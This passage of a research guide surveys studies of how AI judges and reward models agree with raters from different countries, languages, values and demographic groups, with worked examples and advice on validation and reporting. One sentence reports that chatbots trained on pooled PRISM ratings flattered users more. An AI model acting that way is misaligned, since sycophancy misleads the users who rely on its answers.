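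Next, 21 AI models answered the same requests in their own words, and a judge built on GPT-4o placed their answers on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular and self-expressive side. 59% of people were more traditional than every model, more focused on survival than every model, or both.

The variation was among people within each country, including the United States, so the survey is not evidence that Indians or Brazilians as a whole want different answers from Americans. Some of that variation is noise, because each person made only about seven choices on each dimension. If people chose at random, their averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. But noise is a poor explanation for why 21 models ended up in the same corner. The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some shifted toward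 traditional and survival values.

The models' similarity matters because developers usually collect candidate answers by sampling from AI models. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular reply saying that healing takes time. If the models write only secular replies, raters cannot show that they would have preferred a religious one, and the judge's preference for secular replies does not lower its agreement with them.

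Suppose a judge always prefers the secular reply to the religious one, raters in country A do too, and raters in country B always prefer the religious one. On all other comparisons, the judge agrees with each group 80% of the time.

| Comparisons that offer a religious and a secular reply | Agreement with country A | Agreement with country B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
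| 15% | 83% | 68% | 15 points |
| 60% | 92% | 32% | 60 points |

The judge and the raters are the same in every row. The size of the gap depends entirely on how often the answers contain something raters disagree about.

The second and third rows use figures from the study. When the researchers sampled four answers to the same request independently, the set included a traditional answer 15% of the time and a survival answer 30% of the time, averaged across models. They then asked one model to write all four at once, with the prompt "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The shares rose to 60% and 53%, although the prompt named no particular values. Zhang and colleagues call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely.

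They also tested whether the new answers helped models learn people's preferences. Four common ways of steering or training a model worked better with answers from one model prompted this way than with the original PRISM answers, which came from 21 models. They used the same kind of sampling to collect Community Alignment.

When used to validate a judge, this method can exaggerate the gap in ordinary use, because it fills the test set with contrasts that users may rarely see. A developer should report agreement on ordinary answers as well as on deliberately varied ones, and ask local raters whether the "traditional" answers sound like a real person or a caricature.

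### Comparing the judge with national surveys

International polls allow the same cheap first check as OpinionQA does for groups within the United States. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from international surveys on subjects such as politics, religion and technology. It scores how closely a model's answers match a country's with a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

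similarity = 1 − [H(M) − (H(P) + H(Q)) / 2]

P is the model's probability for each option, Q is the share of the country's respondents who chose it, and M is the average of P and Q. H is entropy in bits, so the part in square brackets is the between-group share of entropy described earlier, with the model and the country as the two groups. A score of 1 means P and Q match exactly, and 0 means they have no option in common.

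This measure ignores the order of the options, unlike OpinionQA's. It gives about 0.86 for the four-option question used earlier to explain OpinionQA's score, compared with 0.70 on OpinionQA's measure. Some software returns the square root of the divergence, which would lower the 0.86 to 0.63. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same formula.

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) used 245 of these questions to compare models before and after developers trained them to be chatbots. Llama 2 began 2.5 points closer to Nigeria than to the United States and ended 3.5 points closer to the United States. It was 0.3 points closer to the United States than to Jordan before the training and 4.5 points closer after it. The models' relative closeness to Germany and Australia barely changed. All the models date from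 2023.

Newer models show a similar pattern. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) gave eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, 144 questions from the World Values Survey. They used OpinionQA's measure to compare the models' answers with those of people in 66 countries. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile, but only 0.788 with Myanmar and 0.786 with Egypt. Although DeepSeek is a Chinese company, its model was not especially close to Chinese opinion.

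A judge can also score high with a country because people there hold typical opinions. The researchers therefore averaged the answers of people in all the countries and checked how well this average matched each country. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the average did, but it matched Chile less well than the average did, despite its score of 0.895. A developer can make the same comparison before concluding that a judge suits a country.

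When Liu and colleagues asked questions in the language of a country's own questionnaire instead of English, the match with that country also improved in over 82% of 240 tests. Averaged over the eight models, the score with China rose from 0.812 to 0.837 and the score with Germany from 0.841 to 0.861. The 2023 work on GlobalOpinionQA had found no such improvement, but it covered only one model and three languages. Surveying a judge in English may therefore understate how closely it matches a country's opinions when it works in that country's language.

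Country is also an incomplete description of a rater. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. For each person and model, they averaged over the questions

match = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

They then measured how much of the variance in these scores they could predict from people's countries and from 15 other traits, such as education, income and religion. Country alone explained 7.3% to 27.8% of the variance, depending on the model, at least as much as the 15 traits did together. Country and the traits combined explained 27.8% to 42.8%.

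Differences between countries also remained when the researchers reweighted each country's respondents to have the same mix of traits. The largest gap between countries was 0.09, for Sweden and Bulgaria. The largest gap between groups within a single trait was 0.05, for Protestants and Muslims. Comparing countries is therefore worthwhile, but testing only by country would miss people within each country whom the judge matches poorly.

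The result also depends on the questions. Country explained much less for most of the models on 21 questions about personal values, such as how much a person resembles someone who cares about tradition. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions on current issues may partly capture a country's politics and media. A judge that scores answers about immigration may therefore need separate testing in more countries than one that scores advice about friendship.

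A good match with the overall figure can hide opposite errors for different groups, as with Arena's reward model. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) make the same point about national averages in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*.

### The Starling reward model and American opinion

Reward models can be compared with a national poll more directly. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. They answered each question with each of 181 countries, scored the answers with the Starling 7B reward model, and averaged each country's rank across the questions. For unflattering questions, they reversed the ranking.

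They compared the result with Gallup polls that asked about 1,000 American adults in 2017 and again in 2023 how favorably they saw other countries. The rank correlation was 0.93 with the 2017 poll and 0.85 with the 2023 poll. Starling also ranked the United States above all but one of the other 180 countries. (The exception was Morocco.)

The Starling reward model's agreement with Gallup's American poll doesn't show that it learned American raters' opinions, because its training preferences came from GPT-4 rather than from people. The researchers also had no polls from other countries for comparison. People in many countries might, like Starling, rank Britain, Canada and Japan near the top of Gallup's list and North Korea at the bottom. A stronger test would also correlate the model's ranking with polls from, say, Nigeria, India and Germany, and see whether the American poll fits best.

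The reward model's preferences among countries also failed to carry over to the chatbot trained with it. The chatbot ranked countries much as its base model had, and its ranking correlated little with the reward model's. Ryan and colleagues suggest that training had little effect on opinions about countries because the training prompts rarely involved such opinions. A judge's skew toward one country's views is thus more likely to reach a trained model if the training prompts touch on the subject.

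### Judging creative writing in English and Chinese

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) compared judges with raters in two languages. They collected 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, including stories, poems and speeches. They removed texts with factual or serious grammatical errors and pairs of very different lengths, so that raters' choices would reflect creativity and style. Four people fluent in English rated the English texts, and seven native Mandarin speakers rated the Chinese ones.

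The table shows how often some of the judges chose the text that raters preferred.

| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a reward model that writes out its reasoning | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 56.6% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3% | 52.0% |

The 81.8% score, from one model in one language, is the highest in the study. The 14 general-purpose judges averaged about 55.5% in English and 52.0% in Chinese, and 12 of them did better in English. OpenAI o4-mini scored about three standard errors below chance in Chinese, which suggests that its judgments tended to oppose the raters' preferences and were not just unreliable.

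Ying and colleagues attribute the differences between languages to the models' training data, but they cannot confirm this with their design. The Chinese prompts followed Chinese literary conventions, and different people rated the texts in each language. A lower score in Chinese could come from the language, the genre, the raters' taste or how much the raters agreed with one another.

### Rwandan clinicians and five AI judges

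*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test with local experts. Community health workers in Rwanda wrote questions about patients, and five AI models and local clinicians answered them. Six Rwandan doctors scored about 3,000 of these answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus, possible harm and understanding of the local context. Five AI judges, given four examples of human scoring, scored the same answers on the same criteria.

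A judge matched the doctors on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

| Judge | Criteria matched, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 |
| MedGemma | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient than the doctors on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was harsher on eight. The best jury, a weighted combination of judges, matched the doctors on five. Nearly all the judges gave every answer a perfect score on potential for demographic bias, while the doctors saw problems in some. The most expensive judge cost about 12 cents per answer, compared with $9.17 for the doctors.

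Even the four matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because they compare averages. A judge could give the same average score as the doctors while disagreeing with them about which answers were good. On individual answers, AI judges agreed with doctors less (average kappa 0.22) than doctors agreed with each other (0.32).

The doctors' scores also leave out some disagreement. Two doctors scored each answer separately, then discussed any scores more than a point apart until they were closer. The researchers removed 18 cases that the doctors could not resolve. This works for finding the best clinical view, but it means the judges had to match a consensus instead of the range of local opinion.

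No doctors from other countries scored the answers, so the results cannot show that the judges failed because the doctors were Rwandan. The judges might have done just as badly against British or American doctors. The scoring system may also matter. GPT-4.1 reportedly matched doctors on all 34 criteria in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, but those were yes-or-no checks written for particular cases, which leave less room for judgment than a score from 1 to 5. Williams and colleagues add that a judge may sometimes disagree with the doctors because the judge is right.

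The six doctors were bilingual and scored answers in both English and Kinyarwanda, which gives some evidence about the effect of language. MedGemma's average scores were 0.24 points further from the doctors' in Kinyarwanda than in English, GPT-5's were 0.12 further and Claude's 0.05 further, while GPT-OSS's were 0.13 closer. But the Kinyarwanda answers were to a different set of 108 questions, so harder questions could account for some of the change.

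### Identical content in 23 languages

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of language by changing nothing else. Four general-purpose judges and four reward models scored the same answers in RewardBench and in its professional translations into 22 other languages.

The general-purpose judges' average scores varied by 0.4 to 0.5 points across languages on a 1-to-5 scale. Hindi and Hebrew received some of the highest scores, and Italian, French and Spanish some of the lowest. The reward models gave higher scores to languages with less text on the web (a rank correlation of −0.81), which is surprising because AI models usually perform worse in those languages.

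The usual method of validation misses the problem. If a language adds a fixed amount, b, to every score, the judge compares two answers by calculating

(score of A + b) − (score of B + b) = score of A − score of B

The b cancels when the judge compares answers, so its choice and its agreement rate stay the same in every language. But if a developer accepts every answer above a fixed score, b can change which answers are accepted.

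Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, for example, chose the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. With one cutoff for all languages, 23% of the English answers in a set of safety tests passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One question was why free speech leads to hate speech. A poor answer that accepted the premise scored −4.51 in English and failed, but its Ukrainian translation scored +3.57 and passed.

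Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern. Their acceptance rates differed by 14 to 33 points between the most and least favored languages. Zhou and colleagues found that reward models tended to give higher scores in languages where the text was less predictable to them, but predictability explained only part of the effect.

Subtracting each language's average shift closed about 61% of the gap in acceptance rates. The rest remains partly because a judge may favor different answers in different languages, which no single correction can fix. A team comparing a chatbot's average scores in Hindi and French should therefore expect a difference even if the answers are equally good.

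The study had no raters from different countries, so it measures how the judge changes but not whether the judge agrees less with Hindi speakers than with French speakers.

### Separating language, country and values

Each cause requires a comparison that holds the others still.

| Possible cause | What to keep the same | What to change | Closest existing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Items and raters | The language of the items | Zhou and colleagues' 23 languages, for the judge alone |
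| Country | Items and language | The raters' country | HUMAINE's votes from the US and UK |
| Values | Items, language and country | The raters' values | Zhang and colleagues' survey, for people's choices alone |

Language can cause problems even when all the raters speak English. Ryan and colleagues also tested how well models could guess a secret word from transcripts of a game played by speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English. The base models did about equally badly with all three. After developers trained Mistral 7B to follow instructions, its accuracy rose by 29 points on American English but only 15 on Indian English. A judge validated on American English may understand Indian English less well, and its resulting disagreements with Indian raters could be mistaken for a difference in values.

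A developer can test several causes at once by recruiting bilingual raters. In an invented example, a judge scores answers for users in the United States and India.

| Raters | Language of the items | Judge's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | English | 78% |
| Bilingual Indians | English | 72% |
| The same Indians | Hindi | 65% |

When both groups rate in English, agreement with the judge drops from 78% for American raters to 72% for Indian raters. It drops further, to 65%, when the language changes. If the Indian raters whose values most resemble the Americans' agree with the judge 76% of the time in English, about four of the first six points are associated with differences in values. The other two could come from local knowledge, dialect or how people in each country use the rating scale.

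Bilingual Indians are likely to be better educated and more urban than people who speak only Hindi, so the example cannot give the judge's agreement rate for Hindi speakers as a whole. Measuring that rate requires a separate group of raters who speak only Hindi.

A developer could run the test as follows:

1. Write some of the prompts in each country instead of translating them all from English, because users there may ask about different things. Keep a shared set of translated prompts for comparing countries, and have a bilingual speaker check them.
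2. Collect ordinary answers from the chatbots under test, then add sets that express deliberately different values.
3. Recruit enough people in each country to detect the gap that matters, using the same calculation as for demographic groups.
4. After the labeling, ask raters a few questions from the World Values Survey, so that you can compare people with similar values across countries.
5. Give each bilingual rater half of the items in one language and half in the other, chosen at random, so that nobody labels the same item twice.
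6. Run the judge on every item in both languages. If its choice changes on 15% of the items and the raters' majority changes on only 5%, the judge is probably responsible for most of the drop.
7. Report the agreement rate for each country and language, and also the judge's average score in each language if anyone will use its scores with a fixed cutoff.

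## What to do when the judge matches one group better

A developer who finds too large a gap in agreement between groups, parties or countries can reword the judge's prompt, which costs almost nothing. Collecting examples or training data from the people the judge matches poorly costs more, and paying people to judge the disputed items usually costs more still. Whichever the developer chooses, published claims about the judge should be limited to what the tests covered.

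### Telling the judge whom to imitate

The easiest option is sociodemographic prompting, which adds a line such as "You are 35 to 39 years old" to the judge's instructions. It did little to close gaps between groups in the opinion surveys, but labeling text is a different task. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested it on 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite workplace emails were and how intimate tweets were, using five-point scales. The human labels came from 971 people, and the first two tasks used the *POPQUORN* dataset.

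For each text, the researchers read off the probability that a model gave to each of the five answers. They compared these probabilities with the labels from members of a group, using OpinionQA's similarity score. Then they calculated

effect of the profile = similarity with the profile − similarity without it

Both similarities use the labels of the group named in the profile, so a positive effect means the judge moved closer to the people it was told to imitate.

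Without a profile, the models were closest on average to White and college-educated raters, and they matched men and women about equally well. The gap between White and Black raters averaged 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. As in the earlier *POPQUORN* comparisons, part of this gap comes from the number of raters, because many texts had only one Black rater. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept a single label per group for each text, most of the base models' gap disappeared. The gap also shrank for the instruction-tuned models, but all of them still matched White raters better. The lean toward college graduates is less general, since nine of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closest on offensiveness to people with a high school education or less.

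Adding a profile helped 10 of the 11 base models. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, it helped five, hurt five and left two unchanged. The average effect on these 12 was close to zero, but similarity rose for White raters, men, and people with high school or college educations, and fell for Black and Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees. The researchers describe this as helping majority groups and harming minority groups, although the results for education do not fit that description.

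The losses were largest on offensiveness. The table shows how instruction-tuned models' average offensiveness ratings changed. Ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original five-point scale equals 0.25.

| Group | Group's real difference from the average rater | Change in the judge's rating after adding the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
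| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |

The two columns would match if the profiles worked as intended. Women rated the comments almost exactly as everyone else did, but the judge became noticeably harsher when given a profile describing a woman. Similarity fell by 0.035 for women and for Asian raters, by 0.074 for Black raters and by 0.087 for Black women.

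The judges probably rated the comments at least as offensive as Black raters did even without a profile, since adding one reduced their similarity to Black raters by nearly as much as it raised their ratings. Exaggeration alone cannot explain that loss. If the judges had started at the average human rating, a rise of 0.080 would have moved them from 0.052 below Black raters to 0.028 above, which is closer.

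Without a profile, the judges' average politeness rating was 0.38, compared with 0.58 for people. Adding a profile tended to raise the ratings, which improved the match. But only five of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction that the group actually differed from the average. A developer would probably gain more from using a small set of human labels to correct the judge's general strictness on each task than from adding profiles.

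After comparing base models with their instruction-tuned counterparts, the researchers suggest instruction tuning as a source of the uneven effect. Using a base model as the judge would not solve the problem, because a profile raised base models' similarity by only 0.014 on average, while instruction-tuned models were 0.077 ahead when neither had a profile. Larger models matched people better but gained no more from a profile. When a second version of the prompt presented the profile as an answer in an interview, it lowered instruction-tuned models' similarity for all 16 groups. The study covers only English text and no closed models, so a developer with a stronger judge should run the same comparison on it, with and without a profile.

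Checking accuracy will not reveal these shifts. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six open models label hateful content while playing invented characters. For each model, they chose 400 characters whose answers to a 62-question political test were at the extremes. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on hate speech was 80.8% with no character and averaged 81.3% with one. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy also hardly changed, but the model flagged 31.5% of statements when playing authoritarian right-wing characters and 36.7% when playing libertarian left-wing ones.

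The differences were much larger on 688 Reddit posts labeled as hateful toward political groups in the original dataset. The table shows how many of them Llama 3.1 70B flagged.

| Target of the post | Left-wing characters | Right-wing characters |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |

Each set of characters was quicker to flag attacks on its own side. Real partisans may do the same, but Civelli and colleagues had no labels from them to compare, so the models may only have acted out a stereotype. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B instead flagged more posts about every target when it played left-wing characters. A developer who asks a model to judge as a Republican can't know which of these behaviors to expect without recruiting Republicans to check.

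### Using labels from the people concerned

Examples of a person's past choices are more informative than a profile, but harder to collect. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tried to imitate 32 trained raters one at a time. The raters compared pairs of chatbot replies from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and could prefer either reply or neither. The judge received one to eight of a rater's earlier choices before predicting the next one. Some versions also received a log of the rater's clicks or a spoken explanation the rater recorded while watching a replay of their session.

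Without examples, the judges predicted 45.2% of choices on harmlessness and 49.6% on helpfulness, where guessing would get 33.3%. Averaged over all versions, examples raised these figures to 48.0% and 51.0%. The researchers recommend Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and explanations, which reached 58.1% and 55.8%, gains of 9.9 and 5.8 points over the same model without examples. They picked it from 64 combinations using the same items they report its accuracy on, so the gain on new items would probably be smaller. Click logs usually lowered accuracy. Explanations helped most, but took about five times as long to collect as the logs.

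Some of the gain came from using each rater's own examples, which made accuracy 2.8 points higher on harmlessness and 4.4 points higher on helpfulness than examples from other raters did. However, the judges could not reliably beat the much simpler method of always guessing each rater's most common answer. That method did 1.9 points better than the average judge on harmlessness and 4.2 points worse on helpfulness, and neither difference was significant.

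The judges did worst when a rater had disagreed with the majority, which is where a developer with an agreement gap most needs them to do well. They predicted the rater's choice in these cases 36.7% of the time on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness. He and colleagues point out that always predicting the majority's choice would score zero on these items, but random guessing would score about 33%. Raters who often disagreed with others were also harder to imitate overall. The researchers warn against treating the method as a replacement for human raters.

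A long description of a person does not replace that person's labels either. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 participants in PRISM, the 75-country dataset described earlier, to return two years later and rank conversations with four chatbots. GPT-4o then ranked the same conversations after reading each participant's demographics, values and written wishes for how an AI should behave. It picked the participant's favorite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings from the same session matched their top-ranked choice 68.8% of the time. These figures don't measure how much the descriptions improved GPT-4o's accuracy.

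GPT-4o ranked the four chatbots much as the participants did (a correlation of 0.99), although it swapped the top two. A correlation across only four chatbots is weak evidence of agreement on individual choices. GPT-4o also ranked the first conversation it saw as the best 33.8% of the time and the last only 15.0%, while people slightly favored the last. Anyone testing a judge should shuffle the order of the conversations.

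Kirk and colleagues mostly tested the chatbots themselves. Each participant asked a question and chose among four opening answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one.

| Chatbot | How often participants preferred its opening answer |
|---|---|
| Prompted with the participant's background or a summary of their preferences | 17.7% |
| Unadapted Llama model | 22.0% |
| Trained on all PRISM participants' ratings | 28.5% |
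| Trained on the same ratings, with an adjustment for each participant | 31.8% |

The prompted chatbot's shorter answers account for much of its poor result. Most of the gain came from training on a varied pool of raters, and tailoring to the individual added little. A developer with a limited budget might therefore do better to broaden the judge's training data than to build a separate judge for each person. The trained chatbots also flattered users more, and another AI model scored their sycophancy 0.5 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10.

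Reward models can learn from a group's labels directly. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, used PRISM ratings to train separate reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They started from a general reward model and looked for pairs of answers where it disagreed with a country's raters. They then reduced the influence of the strongest disagreements with the formula

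weight = the smaller of 1 and e^((reward of the raters' choice − reward of the other answer) / β)

The setting β controls how quickly the weight falls. With β = 1, a pair has a weight of 0.37 if the general model scored the raters' choice one point lower than the other answer, and 0.05 if three points lower. The researchers reasoned that a large disagreement was more likely to be an error or an extreme view.

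The table shows results for a small reward model from OpenAssistant, averaged over the seven countries. The last column covers only the pairs the unadapted model got wrong, so its score there is zero by definition.

| Training data | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy on pairs where the general model disagreed with the raters |
|---|---|---|
| None from the country | 58.6% | 0% |
| All the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
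| Only pairs where the two disagreed | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Mostly such pairs, with strong disagreements weighted down | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Training the reward model only on pairs where the general model disagreed with the country's raters made it less accurate than a coin toss, because it lost the preferences those raters shared with everyone else. The best version also trained on some pairs where the general model mildly agreed with the raters, and it gained 4.8 points overall. It still sided against the raters on about 71% of the original disagreements, and the overall figures imply that it got wrong about 12% of the pairs the general model had got right.

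The gain almost vanished with a better starting model. Tülu 3, a newer and larger reward model, scored 62.6% without any data from the countries and 63.0% in its best adapted version. Even unadapted, it scored slightly higher than the OpenAssistant model did after ordinary training on each country's data, so replacing a weak general judge may be worth trying first. Differences between single countries are unreliable because the test set included only 15% of the participants, which would be six people from a country with 40.

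### Keeping people for the items that divide groups

If neither prompting nor extra data closes the gap, the developer can let the judge label the items that groups agree on and have people label the rest. The hard part is finding the divisive items without paying people to label everything.

1. Have raters from every group label a few hundred items, and run the earlier shuffling test for items where the groups' majorities differ.
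2. Look for topics that contain more of these reversals than the rest, and send every new item on those topics to people.
3. Train a second reward model on labels from the poorly matched group and run it alongside the judge. Send items to people when the two disagree. This borrows the filter that Oh and colleagues used to choose training data, which they have not tested for this purpose.
4. Send people a random sample of the remaining items too, to see how many divisive ones the other steps missed.

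The Ghost Annotator study suggested that the judge's own confidence is a poor filter. Disagreement among invented characters is also a weak signal. In Civelli and colleagues' test on political posts, at least one of the largest model's characters disagreed with the others on 96% of posts, but there were hundreds of characters, so a single odd answer was enough.

Suppose a judge agrees equally often with groups A and B on 800 of 1,000 items, and 30 points more often with group A on the other 200, which are divisive. Its overall gap is 6 points. The developer's filter sends 300 items to people, including 160 of the divisive ones. The judge labels the other 700, of which 40 are divisive, and its gap on those 700 is 40 / 700 × 30, or about 1.7 points. With 11 raters per group per item, people supply 6,600 labels instead of the 22,000 needed for the full set. At the 45 cents per label that Rastogi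 and colleagues paid for image ratings, that is about $3,000 instead of $9,900.

When groups disagree, human labels can't show which group is right, and merging them would favor the larger group. It is better to record each group's majority label and decide openly what the product should do, for example by letting users choose a stricter or looser filter. When a judge scores millions of answers in training, people can't review them all. On topics known to divide groups, the developer can instead give both answers in a comparison the same reward, so that training does not push the model toward either side.

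### Narrowing the claim

Developers should state the judge's limits even if they have reduced the gap, and doing so takes little extra work once they have compared the groups. Describing a judge as "aligned with humans" gives a buyer almost no information. A useful statement includes who the raters were, what population they represent, the agreement rate for each group with its uncertainty interval, and what nobody tested.

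The example below describes an invented judge for a health-advice chatbot. Its intervals assume the same intraclass correlation of 0.05 as before.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge | Exact model version, full prompt and date of the test |
| Task | Choosing the kinder of two replies in English |
| Rater pool | 244 US adults from a paid online panel, half under 45 and half Democrats, the rest Republicans, with 20 labels each on a shared set of 220 items |
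| Screening | An attention test, with nobody removed for disagreeing |
| Population | The chatbot's US users, 70% of whom are under 45 |
| Overall agreement, weighted by age | 76% (74 to 78) |
| Agreement by age | Under 45: 78% (76 to 80). 45 and over: 72% (70 to 74). Gap: 6 points (3 to 9) |
| Agreement by party | Democrats: 76% (74 to 78). Republicans: 74% (72 to 76). Gap: 2 points (−1 to 5) |
| Weakest topic | Religion, 44 items. Under 45: 70% (66 to 74). 45 and over: 52% (47 to 57) |
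| Not tested | Other countries and languages, independents, people outside online panels, raters' religious beliefs |
| Supported use | Comparing versions of the chatbot for its US users, with people judging replies about religion |

The overall figure applies only to this mix of users. If the company began selling the chatbot to retirement homes, the relevant figure would be closer to 72%, and closer to 52% on religion. The two-point party gap doesn't prove equal treatment, because the interval includes gaps of up to five points. To claim equal treatment, a developer has to choose the largest acceptable gap in advance and collect enough labels to rule out anything larger.

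The statement should have an expiry date because it covers one version of the judge and one prompt, and a change to either could change the gap. Raters change too, as Chatbot Arena's voters did when they became stricter. What raters want from an AI may change more slowly than their verdicts. After two years, 92% of the returning PRISM participants agreed that what they had written about how an AI should behave still described their preferences, although nearly half made some edits, mostly small.

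### Objections to adapting a judge to a group

One objection is that any judge built to represent a group will stereotype its members. The offensiveness results support this for prompts, since the women's profile introduced a difference that real women's labels did not show. Using real labels reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a judge trained on Chilean ratings still treats Chileans as a single group. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that national averages can hide minorities within a country. Demographic traits also explain little of the variation between individual raters. The best defense is to use a group's judge only to estimate that group's overall labels, check it against labels from several subgroups, and never use it to guess what one user thinks.

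Adaptation could also entrench views that a group might otherwise question or abandon. If most of a country's raters prefer answers that demean a minority, a reward model trained on their choices will favor such answers, and chatbots trained with it will produce more of them. Oh and colleagues designed their weights partly to reduce the influence of harmful preferences. But the weights depend only on how strongly a preference conflicts with the general model's scores, so they would also reduce the influence of legitimate views that the model scores badly. The raters whose choices trained the general model would then determine what counts as extreme. Having a person review the strongest conflicts and record a reason for each exclusion would be slower, but others could check those decisions.

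The case against adapting the judge to each group is strongest for safety rules. A ban on threats or on instructions for making weapons should not depend on who reads the text, and a moderation judge that protects liberals from abuse in one setting and conservatives in another would be hard to defend. For such rules, one written standard is better than a judge for each group. Developers can still compare groups to check whether the judge applies the standard evenly, for instance whether it misses more threats against Republicans than against Democrats.

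If a narrow group writes the common standard, it can still build its own views into it. In DICES, safety experts and ordinary raters often reached different verdicts. The developer can ask raters from each group to apply a draft of the standard before the judge does. If the groups disagree about what the words mean, clearer definitions and examples may be enough. If they understand the standard and still object to it, changing the judge won't resolve the objection, and whoever is responsible for the policy has to decide whether to revise it.
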